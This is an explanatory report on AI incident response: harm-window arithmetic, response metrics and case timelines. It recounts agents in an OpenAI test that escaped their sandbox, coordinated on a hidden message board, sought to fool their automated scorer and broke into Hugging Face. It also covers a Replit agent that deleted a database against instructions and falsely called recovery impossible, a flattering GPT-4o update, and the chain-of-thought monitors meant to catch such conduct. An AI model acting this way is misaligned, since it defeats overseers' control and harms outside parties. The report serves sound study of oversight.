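# Incident response and containment for AI systems: response times, shutdown and human control

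## What is an AI incident, and how is response time measured?

Incident response is the organised work of noticing that a computer system has gone wrong, limiting the damage and fixing it. Companies and governments developed it for hacked networks and failed servers, and they now also use it for AI, for instance when a chatbot gives dangerous advice or a program with access to company files deletes the wrong ones. The damage depends partly on what went wrong and partly on how long people or software take to notice the problem, decide what to do and stop it.

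An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's outputs, actions or failure cause harm or come close to it. *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, an OECD policy paper, defines "AI incident" more narrowly, as actual harm, and calls potential danger an "AI hazard". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) found the same split across the field. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes near misses, while the European Union's AI Act limits "serious incident" to harm that has happened. The wider definition is more useful for studying response times, because a near miss also has a time when it began and a time when somebody caught it.

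Many AI systems now act as agents, which are AI models connected to tools, files or accounts so that they can take actions as well as write text. A monitor is software, often another AI model, that watches a system's activity and raises alerts. Providers usually run several monitors at different speeds. Sidhu and colleagues describe fast filters that screen each input and output, slower filters that re-examine whatever the fast ones flagged, and periodic reviews of stored logs to look for failures that both missed. A system that "has monitoring" might therefore raise an alert within a second or only at the next log review.

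### The response cycle

The reference text for incident response is Special Publication 800-61 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, April 2025), divides the work into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response itself. Lessons from all six are used to improve the whole process. The previous edition, from 2012, had a simpler cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson and colleagues explain that the cycle suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and usually over within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, which is too long for an organisation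 to wait before it learns from an incident.

Suppose a company lets an agent edit its customer database, and the agent starts replacing correct addresses with wrong ones. The outcome depends heavily on preparation. The company should already have decided which roles have the authority to disconnect or shut down a system, and it should have logs, tested backups and a rehearsed plan.

Detection begins when a monitor, an employee or a customer picks up a sign of trouble. During triage, responders check that the incident is real and estimate how severe and urgent it is. Nelson and colleagues warn against handling incidents in order of arrival, since resources are limited and a minor case may have arrived before a serious one. Containment then keeps the incident from spreading, here perhaps by revoking the agent's permission to write to the database.

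Once the damage stops growing, responders remove the cause. In an ordinary intrusion, that means deleting the malicious software, disabling the accounts the attacker took over and fixing the weakness the attacker used to get in. Staff then restore the addresses from a clean backup and check the restored system before and after it goes back into use. They share the lessons with whoever can act on them, ideally while the work is still under way.

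The steps overlap in practice and can conflict. A team that leaves an attacker active to gather evidence learns more but also gives the attacker time to reach other systems. Nelson and colleagues call that kind of deliberate delay dangerous.

### How AI incidents differ from ordinary computer incidents

NIST's guide covers cybersecurity incidents, which it defines as events that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, or that breach law or security policy. Its examples all involve an attacker. An AI incident can happen without one, such as when a model gives a legitimate user bad medical advice but no data is leaked and nobody gains unauthorized access.

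Conventional faults also tend to repeat. Responders can reproduce the failure with the same input, find and patch the defect, then rerun the test to confirm that the patch works. Microsoft, in an account of its own practice, argues that this routine doesn't work for AI because the same prompt may produce a harmful answer one day and a harmless one the next. The cause may be an interaction between training data, later adjustments to the model, the user's context and any retrieved documents, and investigators may narrow down these factors without isolating a single defect. Because one passed test is weak evidence that a repair worked, Microsoft monitors the system for a period after each stage of the repair.

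The warning signs also differ. Security teams traditionally watch network traffic, logins and file changes, all of which can look normal while a chatbot gives out dangerous instructions. Signs of that problem include strange patterns in the outputs, a shift in content filter scores or more user complaints. According to Microsoft, many organisations do not yet collect such signals and may first hear of an incident from customers or social media. Privacy settings that keep few logs are desirable, but they make it harder to establish later what a user saw.

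*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incident records at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. This fits the claim that conventional monitors miss many AI problems, though the immaturity of the AI services explains some of the gap. Of those services, 45.9% were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service.

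The study gives weaker support to the idea that AI failures resist patching. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the severe AI incidents, and engineers resolved only 7.6% by changing code, but this was mainly because rolling back to an earlier version or improvising a workaround is quicker than writing and releasing new code. Only 14.5% of the severe incidents showed up as bad output. The rest were slow service and failed deployments, which are common problems in large cloud services.

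The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) likewise assumes that an AI system's behaviour changes during operation, so fixed procedures and patches are not enough and organisations should expect some incidents. It keeps the four-phase cycle and adds two criteria for the emergency phases. Observability is how well people can understand the system's state, the basis for its decisions and the flow of its data. Controllability is the ability to deliberately halt, modify or otherwise steer the system.

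Combining observability and controllability gives four conditions. With both, responders can find the faulty component and isolate it. With observability alone, they can watch the harm but cannot contain it properly. With controllability alone, they can stop the system but don't know which part to stop, so they tend to shut down too much. With neither, the system is effectively unmanaged. In one of the institute's invented cases, a call-centre assistant starts telling customers at 2 pm that all returns are free. The two companies that built and adapted the model find no trace of a change, nobody can name the cause, and management sends the project back to the trial stage. The cases illustrate the framework but do not test it. Under the framework, poor observability makes an incident slower to notice and judge, while poor controllability makes it slower to stop.

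### The harm window

The harm window is the time from the start of harmful behaviour until somebody or something stops it. Detection time (D) runs from the start until a person or monitor notices. Decision time (J, for judgement) runs from the first alert until someone, or some rule, orders an intervention. Stop latency (S) runs from that order until the behaviour has ceased. The length of the window, W, is their sum:

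W = D + J + S

Total harm, H, is the harm rate added up over the window, plus whatever harm continues after the stop:

H = ∫₀ᵂ r(t) dt + L

Here r(t) is the harm done per minute at time t, and L is the harm that lingers after the shutdown. For example, leaked data remain exposed, and a copied password still works. If the rate is constant, the integral is the rate times the length of the window.

In the customer database example, the agent makes 100 harmful changes a minute. Nobody notices for two hours, the staff then spend 20 minutes judging what they see, and stopping the agent takes one minute. The window is 141 minutes, and the agent makes 14,100 harmful changes in that time.

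| Improvement | Harm window | Harmful changes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 141 min | 14,100 | – |
| Halve stop latency | 140.5 min | 14,050 | 0.4% |
| Halve decision time | 131 min | 13,100 | 7% |
| Halve detection time | 81 min | 8,100 | 43% |

Even an instant stop would prevent only 100 changes, less than 1% of the total. A faster off switch is a poor investment for this company while it takes two hours to notice a problem.

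That result depends on the example's numbers. Once detection is fast, the stop becomes the bottleneck. Suppose a monitor flags the agent after five seconds and a rule triggers the stop one second later, but the stop still takes a minute. The window is now 66 seconds, the agent makes 110 changes, and halving the stop latency would avoid 50 of them.

The benefit of a faster response also depends on how the harm accumulates. If the harm rate starts at one change a minute and doubles every 20 minutes, the original 141-minute window produces about 3,800 changes, and halving the detection time removes 88% of them. But if the agent sends the whole customer database to an outside server in its first minute, nearly all the harm is in L, and no realistic improvement in the later steps would reduce it much.

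### Averages, and when the clock starts

Organisations mostly report averages over many incidents. Mean time to detect is the average detection time. Mean time to respond is the average time from the first alert to the first intervention, which is roughly decision time. Mean time to contain is the average time from detection until the harm can no longer spread, so it includes both decision time and stop latency. For the database incident, the three values are 120, 20 and 21 minutes. The abbreviation MTTR is ambiguous because the R can stand for respond, repair, recover or resolve. *Incident response metrics*, a guide from the incident software vendor Rootly, advises teams to pick one meaning and define when the measurement starts and stops.

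Whether a response counts as fast can depend on when the clock starts. *Quantifying AI Impact in Post-Compromise Incident Response* (Abid and Nanda, 2025) proposes a measure of containment time for attacks in which intruders use AI tools. It counts from detection and rates ten minutes or less as good and more than 20 minutes as poor. Abid and Nanda set these thresholds themselves and tried them out in two simulated scenarios. A company that takes two hours to notice an incident and nine minutes to contain it would rate as good on this measure.

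Better detection can even make such a score worse. If a new monitor had flagged the database agent after ten minutes, when there was little evidence, the staff might have needed 40 minutes to reach a decision. Time to contain would have risen from 21 minutes to 41, while the harm window would have fallen from 141 minutes to 51.

It is also hard to determine when an incident starts and ends. Responders often learn when the harmful behaviour began only by going through the logs afterwards, and incidents that nobody notices are left out of the averages. Sidhu and colleagues list as open problems when a single AI incident begins and ends, and whether a failure that recurs, or that appears in many deployments of one model, counts once or many times. Ordinary IT departments have a milder form of the problem. Boise State University's *Average time to resolve incident* includes the time until the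 customer confirms the fix, often the next day or later, so it partly measures how quickly customers reply.

Averages are even more misleading when a few incidents cause most of the harm. If nine incidents last ten minutes each and a tenth lasts 24 hours, the mean is 153 minutes, which is far from the length of any of them. If all ten cause harm at the same rate, the long incident accounts for 94% of the total, and halving the length of the other nine would reduce the total by only 3%.

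Real incidents seem to follow this pattern. *Rethinking Reliability* (Nash, 2022) found many short incidents and a long tail in a collection of almost 10,000 software failures. Losses are also concentrated in a few events. NotPetya, a single destructive malware campaign, accounted for nearly 20% of the money lost in the 103 extreme cyber events covered by the Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020). AI incidents plausibly share the pattern, since a flaw in a model is present in every copy of it.

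With data of this kind, an average can vary widely even when nothing has changed. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024) simulated 25 incidents a month, all drawn from one long-tailed distribution with a mean of 15 minutes. Some months averaged under five minutes and others far more, so a manager looking at the chart would have seen improvement followed by collapse. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a report from Google, Davidovič simulated an improvement that always worked. According to Blameless' *What are MTTx metrics good for*, the mean time to repair still got worse in 38%, 40% and 20% of the runs for three companies.

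Sources disagree about whether time measurement is still useful given this problem. Surfing Complexity holds that trends in the mean convey no useful information. jabenninghoff, in *Measuring incidents*, agrees that the mean is misleading but would keep measuring, using the median or the geometric mean for the typical case and looking at the extremes separately. The second position seems better, provided that the extremes do get examined, because the median can hide them. In the example of ten incidents, the median is ten minutes and would still be ten minutes if the 24-hour incident had lasted a week.

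The same caution applies to comparisons between kinds of system. Chen and colleagues report that generative AI incidents took an average of 1.12 time units to mitigate, compared with 0.65 for other services (they withhold the real durations). Minor AI incidents stayed open longest because engineers left them waiting, which raised the AI average. But AI incidents took longer at every level of severity, which makes the difference more believable than the two averages alone would.

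### In the loop and on the loop

How long the decision takes depends on a person's role in the process. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene.

If a person must approve each change to the customer database and recognises the first bad one, there is no harm window. But at 100 changes a minute, the reviewer has 0.6 seconds for each, so the company must either slow the agent down or accept approvals given without thought. A person on the loop lets the agent run at full speed, but the harm begins before that person acts, and detecting it, deciding what to do and stopping the agent all take time.

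An automated response is a containment action that software takes without waiting for a person's approval. For example, the software may stop the system at once and leave a person to reverse the decision. Alternatively, it can propose a stop and wait for approval. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider automating some containment actions, and recommend that staff remain able to choose and carry out such actions by hand. Automation can cut decision time to almost nothing, but it also acts on alerts that a person might have dismissed. In the Microsoft records that Chen and colleagues studied, 11.0% of the AI incidents that monitors raised were false alarms, compared with 3.8% in other services. Most of those monitors checked for outages and slow service. If monitors for harmful behaviour had the same false alarm rate as the AI monitors, and every alert stopped the system,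 about one stop in nine would be a false stop, in which the system was doing nothing harmful.

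## Where does the time go in real AI incidents?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Few AI incidents are documented in as much detail. Both companies published timelines, some with times to the minute, so most stages of the response can be timed.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products so it could measure the models' full capabilities. The test environment was meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August 2026, the agents got onto the internet anyway and turned an internal server for software packages into a message board. Wijk, Cotra and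 Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which later attacked Hugging Face. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how an automated scorer would mark them so they could fool it.

### The warnings before the breach

The first message on the board dates from 12 May, during a training run. Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and also saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. The earliest instance of this internet access in OpenAI's timeline is from that same evening. Both behaviours led to the breach 46 days later.

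On 27 June, a cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so responders may have expected some hacking during a run and taken the scan for an overenthusiastic attempt at the task. They also seem to have missed that agents had gained administrator rights on the package server the evening before, and found the evidence only on 5 July.

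By then the agents' traffic had knocked the server out. While staff were restoring it, they found an account that nobody at the company had authorised and opened a security incident at 19:50 (all times here are UTC). They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running at 01:16 the next morning, less than five and a half hours after opening the incident. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents were on the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

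Responders repaired the server quickly on 5 and 6 July, but they diagnosed only part of the problem. They treated the incident as a compromised server, so they closed the flaw they had found and cleaned up after it. They did not address the agents' tendency to look for such flaws and share them. OpenAI had trained the model that drove the incident while the old message board and the internet access were available, and rebuilding the server did not undo the effects of that training.

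OpenAI says the leaders of the response did not know that the message board existed or how much the agents' communication mattered. Yet an internal team had seen the board in May, and on-call staff had identified it on 27 June, eight days before the incident was opened. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in how it escalated early warning signs contributed to the incident. It has since drawn up a new escalation protocol.

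It is doubtful that stopping the run on 27 June would have prevented the breach. OpenAI intervened more drastically than that on 5 July, and the agents were back on the internet within two days of the rebuild. An earlier stop, followed by the same diagnosis and the same quick restart, might only have changed when the breach happened. OpenAI would have had a better chance of preventing it by connecting the May observation, the June alert and the July outage, and by keeping the evaluations off until somebody understood why the agents kept getting onto the internet.

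### A weekend at Hugging Face

Hugging Face had far less time. Its servers first leaked secrets to the agents at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. The last action its investigators recovered was at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, according to the company's later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The harm window was just under 58 hours.

It is less clear how much of the 58 hours was detection time. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, that it detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If that means Monday, at least 43 of those hours passed before staff responded.

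Software detected signs of trouble before people acted. Hugging Face uses language models to sort through its security logs, and the company credits this system with connecting the signals and flagging the compromise. Two summaries of the company's longer timeline of 27 July disagree about what went wrong. According to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), the system connected the signals but did not rate them as critical enough to page the on-call staff, which delayed the response. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* says the signals were never properly connected while the attack was running. The company's own disclosure fits ZenML's version better. In both versions, the sensors worked but the alert was not ranked highly enough. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages a responder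 within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend was part of the problem.

OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also came on weekends. Three alerts are too few to rule out chance, but at weekends the person on call tends to make the first judgement and may know little about the experiment that set off the alert.

The delay was damaging because the agents worked fast. Of the roughly 17,600 actions that investigators reconstructed, noze reports 7,677 on the Saturday and 3,892 on the Sunday. By the start of Monday, the agents had carried out about 94% of their actions. Working Hugging Face credentials appeared on the agents' message board only 26 minutes after the first leak. The agents went from a single server to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

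A responder paged on Saturday morning could therefore have prevented most of the spread, but probably not the loss of the first credentials. That loss is part of L in the harm formula, the harm that remains after the stop, and the company had to replace those credentials however quickly it acted.

The volume of activity also made the signals harder to interpret. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face on having to connect thousands of weak signals from several systems while the agents kept trying new paths. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, so the few that succeeded were mixed in with thousands of failures.

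Hugging Face first sent the attack logs to commercial AI models for analysis, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands, a problem that few incident plans foresee. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team then switched to a model it could run on its own machines and used it to finish the analysis in hours, work that the company estimates would normally take days. The disclosure does not include the time lost in switching.

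The direct damage was small for an intrusion this deep. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets apparently connected with the benchmark and a related one. But Hugging Face had to replace credentials across its systems and rebuild the affected machines.

### From the July alert to the last shutdown

Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July, OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask whether its own data were affected. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts this contact on 16 July, going by a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference.)

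At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity around the package server inside OpenAI's own network. This was the alert that finally led to a stop, though it had no obvious connection to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes later. That interval is the cleanest measurement of decision time in the record, because OpenAI logged both ends of it.

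By 14:43 the agents had read 956 secrets from a company credential store. By 15:59 they had full control of a machine in the research cluster, and at 16:48 one of them created an administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before the stop began, an agent solved the exercise it had originally been assigned.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind and asked the company to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because an attacker had used them. Its investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies had been working on the same incident for days, each with part of the evidence, and learned this through a routine request.

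Ending the active runs and blocking new ones took until some time on 20 July. In the first hours of that day, responders also deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. Shutting down the models took longer:

- By 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported that every workload using the family of research models was down.
- On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the model chiefly responsible, along with models derived from it.
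- On 29 July, it shut down one more saved version from the same family, which saw little traffic and which staff had found only after the earlier shutdowns.

OpenAI has not reported any harm from these remaining copies after 20 July, so the last nine days were a precaution and do not belong in the harm window. Those days do show how hard it can be to switch off a model when different teams are using many saved versions of it for different jobs, because somebody has to know where every version is.

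### Counting the days

With 12 May as the start and 20 July as the end, the misconduct inside OpenAI went on for 69 days, with one interruption.

| Interval (2026) | Length | Stage | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May – 26 May | 14 days | Detection | Agents exchanged messages and nobody noticed |
| 26 May – 27 June | 32 days | Decision | A team had seen messages and internet access, but no stop followed |
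| 27 June – 5 July | 8 days | Decision | On-call staff had advised against a stop |
| 5 July – 7 July | 2 days | Interruption | Staff rebuilt the server and evaluations were off |
| 7 July – 19 July | 12 days | Detection | Evaluations ran again and no alert reached the responders |
| 19 July, 12:03 – 17:37 | 5 h 34 min | Decision | Responders investigated the alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 – 20 July | up to 30 h | Stopping | Staff ended runs and blocked new ones |

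The alert of 19 July came 54 days after the first observation and 22 days after the June alert. Of the 54 days, 40 count as decision time, because a person or a monitor had already noticed the behaviour but nobody had ordered an intervention. Another 12 count as detection time, though this classification favours OpenAI, which had restarted the same kind of evaluation after three warnings about it. Halving the time taken to stop the runs would have saved at most 15 hours out of 69 days.

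How the time divides between detection and decision depends on whose knowledge starts the clock. If the clock starts when the people leading the response understand the problem, the 40 days count as detection time, and OpenAI's decision time shrinks to the five and a half hours on 19 July. A company could report that figure honestly and look quick. The definition used here starts the clock when anyone notices the problem. It fits this case better because it shows how long the information was inside the company before it reached the people who needed it.

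### Would the new monitor have caught it?

OpenAI's main response to the incident is better monitoring. Its current monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, and alert staff to signs of misconduct. OpenAI writes that if this system had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Part of this is easy to believe because the agents reasoned quite openly about what they were doing. One that declined to join in wrote: "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." Even a fairly simple monitor could flag text like that. It would also have had time to give warning, because the new message board appeared at 16:01 on 8 July, 60 hours before the first leak from Hugging Face. A monitor could have missed the early messages and still given a day's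 notice.

The claim is nonetheless a retrospective estimate. OpenAI says it used what it learned while reviewing the incident to make its monitor better at recognising these types of behaviour. A monitor adjusted this way should do well on that incident, but this is weak evidence of how it would do on a new kind of misconduct, which is what the agents' behaviour was in July. OpenAI does not say how much the version behind the estimate depends on those adjustments.

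Coverage may matter more than the adjustments to the monitors. Before the incident, OpenAI already had monitors of this type on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. Connecting the older monitors to the evaluations might have produced an alert in time. OpenAI has not published a separate estimate for that, so there is no way to tell how much of the gain comes from a better monitor and how much from the added coverage.

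There is no published false alarm rate for the estimate either. Wijk and colleagues say these experiments involved tens of thousands of agents. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 agents, staff would have to review 200 false alerts from one set of experiments, in a test where hacking is the assigned task. Staff who see that many are likely to start dismissing alerts without checking them.

Even a correct and timely page would have helped only if responders had then stopped the runs. The people who received the 27 June alert investigated it and let the run continue. If responders had worked at the pace of 19 July, a page 24 hours before the breach would have left them about 18 hours to end the runs. That is probably enough, though OpenAI did not completely block the evaluation until 20 July. The company now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot dismiss a severe alert within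 30 minutes, which would leave more time if they follow the rule.

A day's notice is also short compared with the notice OpenAI already had. The team's observation came 46 days before the breach, the scanning alert 14 days before, and the 5 July security incident more than five days before. An alert about network scanning leaves the responder to guess at the reason, but a chain-of-thought monitor could have quoted an agent's plan to attack another company, leaving much less to guess. If the monitor works as OpenAI expects, its larger benefit may be helping responders decide faster.

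Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly confirmed the monitoring estimate. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI gave them over a thousand transcripts but chose the period the transcripts would cover, 26 June to 13 July. Their review did not cover OpenAI's investigation or planned remedies. They did not see the technical report before it came out and did not check its claims. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but did not say whether the estimate was one of them.

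### Other cases

Most other public cases are shorter, and their timelines are much thinner. In the table below, a dash marks a missing time.

| Case | Onset | Detection | Decision | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update (OpenAI) | 24–25 April 2025 | By 27 April | 27–28 April | About 29 April |
| Grok posts (xAI) | 7 July 2025, about 11 pm Pacific time | Morning of 8 July | – | 8 July, about 3 pm |
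| Database deletion (Replit agent) | July 2025 | After the deletion | None possible | Over before anyone noticed |
| Training incident (OpenAI) | September 2026 | By a monitor | – | – |
| Evaluation incidents (Anthropic) | 2026 | On later review | – | – |

The GPT-4o incident came from a model update, with no attack or agents involved. OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company watched usage and complaints for two days and concluded on Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap. On Monday it began a rollback, which took about a day. Here too there had been an earlier signal, as some expert testers had told the company before the release that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because its measured results looked good. Stopping the problem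 took a much larger share of the time than in the Hugging Face case, because replacing a model for hundreds of millions of users without causing an outage is slow.

Grok, the chatbot that answers users on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages for about 16 hours after a change to its instructions, until its developer xAI switched off its replies. xAI said only that it first noticed the problem in "the morning", so it could have taken anywhere from about three to nine hours to switch off the replies after that. The change went live late in the evening in California, so much of the 16 hours may have been overnight.

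Response speed was irrelevant in the database case because the harm was complete before anyone could react. Jason Lemkin, an investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit when the agent deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes. He recovered the data with a rollback, even though the agent had told him that recovery was impossible. For failures like this one, an approval step before the deletion or a good backup would help more than any improvement in detection.

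The two cases from 2026 were discovered in different ways. A monitor caught the one at OpenAI, so there was at least a chance to intervene. Anthropic found its evaluation incidents in a later review, when it was too late for a faster stop to help.

Averaging these windows or ranking the companies by them would be a mistake, because there are only a handful of cases and the companies involved supplied most of the facts, including when the clock starts. Small differences in wording can also change how a response appears. The technical report says that early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while the company's blog post of the same day says "should". OpenAI's first statement, on 21 July, described how the models had got into Hugging Face's servers and added that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. The later report shows that the alert concerned OpenAI's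 own network and came six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended. OpenAI has also not published the prompt it gave the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

METR has called for independent investigations of the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests that narrower inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner.

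Independent investigators would still be looking at cases chosen for their severity. A run that a monitor stops after 40 seconds rarely becomes a public report, so the published cases probably make responses look slower than they usually are. It is also hard to judge the staff who advised against a stop on 27 June, because OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its responders looked into that spring. If they looked into a hundred and rightly let 99 of the runs continue, their judgement was reasonable and they were unlucky, but it looks much worse if there were only three such alerts.

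## Does automation shorten response times and reduce harm in other fields?

Only a handful of AI incidents have public timelines, too few to show whether automated response reduces harm. Computer security and road traffic have much longer records, and researchers in both fields have compared outcomes with and without automation.

Most of the security research is about tools that help a person decide. Analysts in a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's networks, work through long queues of alerts, most of which turn out to be harmless. An AI assistant may summarise an alert, look up background or suggest a verdict, but the analyst makes the decision. These studies are therefore mainly evidence about how quickly people decide with AI help. Automatic emergency braking, by contrast, is fully automated, because it acts without waiting for the driver.

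### The cost of data breaches

IBM publishes a widely quoted annual comparison of organisations that automate their security and those that don't. The latest edition, *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026*, covers 602 organisations that suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). More than half reported using AI agents to detect and contain threats. The average breach cost $4.99 million, and organisations that used AI and automation extensively paid $1.93 million less than those that used none (IBM, 2026). They also identified and contained their breaches about 65 days faster, according to Alston Privacy, a law firm's website.

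IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) splits the time into two stages:

| Use of security AI and automation | Days to identify | Days to contain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 212 | 72 | 284 |
| Limited | 183 | 60 | 243 |
| Extensive | 153 | 51 | 204 |

The extensive users finished 80 days sooner than the non-users, and 59 of those days came from noticing the breach earlier. If automation caused the difference, it mainly sped up detection.

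But an organisation that can afford extensive automation can usually afford experienced staff, good logs and tested backups too, and any of these would shorten a breach. In the 2025 figures, organisations with little or no shortage of security skills paid $1.57 million less per breach than those with a severe shortage, not far below the $1.9 million difference for automation. Breaches cost about $201,000 less than average at organisations with tools that automate response steps, and about $197,000 less at those with "quantum security tools". Quantum computers could not yet break the encryption in use at the time, so protection against them can hardly have saved that much. More likely, organisations with strong security departments buy such tools first, and the same may be true of automation.

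IBM is fairly open about the study's weaknesses. The sample is not random, so IBM gives no margins of error. The sample also leans towards organisations with mature security programmes, and the costs rest partly on interviewees' estimates. The 2025 edition left out breaches of more than about 114,000 records, which probably excludes many of the worst losses. The study is biased against automation in one respect, because it covers only breaches and so omits cases where software stops an intruder before any data are at risk.

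Between the two editions, the gap in time shrank from 80 days to 65 but the gap in cost stayed at about $1.9 million, which fits poorly with the idea that speed produces the savings. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that breaches lasting more than 200 days cost $5.65 million on average, compared with $4.32 million for shorter ones. Cause and effect may run the other way here, since a large and complicated breach costs more and takes longer to clean up. The average time to identify and contain a breach rose to 247 days in the 2026 edition, after five years of improvement, although three quarters of organisations now use AI or automation in security.

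### Experiments with security analysts

Randomised trials avoid this problem because chance decides who gets the tool. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) tested Microsoft's AI assistant on 147 security professionals and 149 novices. The participants worked on two simulated attacks, one with ransomware and one with a hijacked email account, and half of them had the assistant. After adjusting for differences in accuracy, professionals with the assistant were 23% faster than those without it, and novices were 26% faster.

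The gains varied a lot between tasks. Professionals with the assistant wrote incident summaries 46% faster, but they took 26% longer to answer questions about how to respond to the attack, the task closest to containment. Edelman and colleagues suggest that loading time caused the slowdown, because the assistant often took more than 20 seconds to open and the response task was by far the shortest. That is plausible, and Microsoft may have fixed the delay since, but any tool that a responder must consult before a quick decision could have the same drawback.

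The novices also misjudged how much time the assistant saved them. On average they thought it had saved 38 minutes, but the group without it took only five minutes longer. Some of that group gave up early, so the five-minute difference understates the real saving. Even so, the gap between the estimated and measured savings is a reason to distrust studies that ask people how much time a tool saves them.

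These trials ran in late 2023 and early 2024, and AI models have improved greatly since. A newer experiment found larger gains. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, randomly assigned 148 participants to investigate two simulated alerts by hand or with a product from Dropzone AI. Those using the product were 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second, and their answers were 22% and 29% more accurate. Dropzone AI supported the project, but the association says the company had no influence on its content.

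*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested an agent from Microsoft, Bono's employer, that sorts emails employees have reported as possible phishing, meaning attempts to trick them into giving away passwords or money. In the trial, 167 analysts each classified 25 emails. One group saw the emails in random order and worked without the agent. For a second group, the agent put the emails it judged malicious first and showed its verdicts and reasons. A third group got the same order but did not know that an agent was involved.

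Bono estimates that analysts who review only the emails the agent flags would find 6.5 times as many malicious ones per minute of work. The estimate falls to 3.1 times under more pessimistic assumptions about the agent's accuracy and the share of malicious emails. Most of the gain came from keeping harmless emails away from the analysts. When analysts went through the whole queue, those with the agent's verdicts spent 50.5 seconds per email and those without them spent 56.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

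Sorting can still considerably shorten the time in which malicious emails can do harm. Suppose a queue holds 100 emails, 12 of them malicious, and an analyst needs 57 seconds for each. If the emails are in random order, the analyst finishes reviewing a malicious email after about 48 minutes on average. If a perfectly accurate agent puts the malicious ones first, the average falls to about six minutes.

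The agent had classified every email in the original collection correctly, so Bono inserted artificial errors to see how people would react. When the agent labeled a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw that verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the group without the agent. Bono concludes that there is little point in showing people the emails the agent has cleared, and that the software may as well close them. The result could equally support hiding the agent's verdict from the person who checks it.

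It is also unclear whether more attacks would get through if the agent closed emails by itself. With the agent's accuracy set at 80%, this arrangement caught 70% of malicious emails on average, compared with 79% for analysts without the agent. The difference was not statistically significant. Bono takes this to mean that the faster process does not reduce protection, but a trial of this size can't rule out that it does.

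### Live security operations

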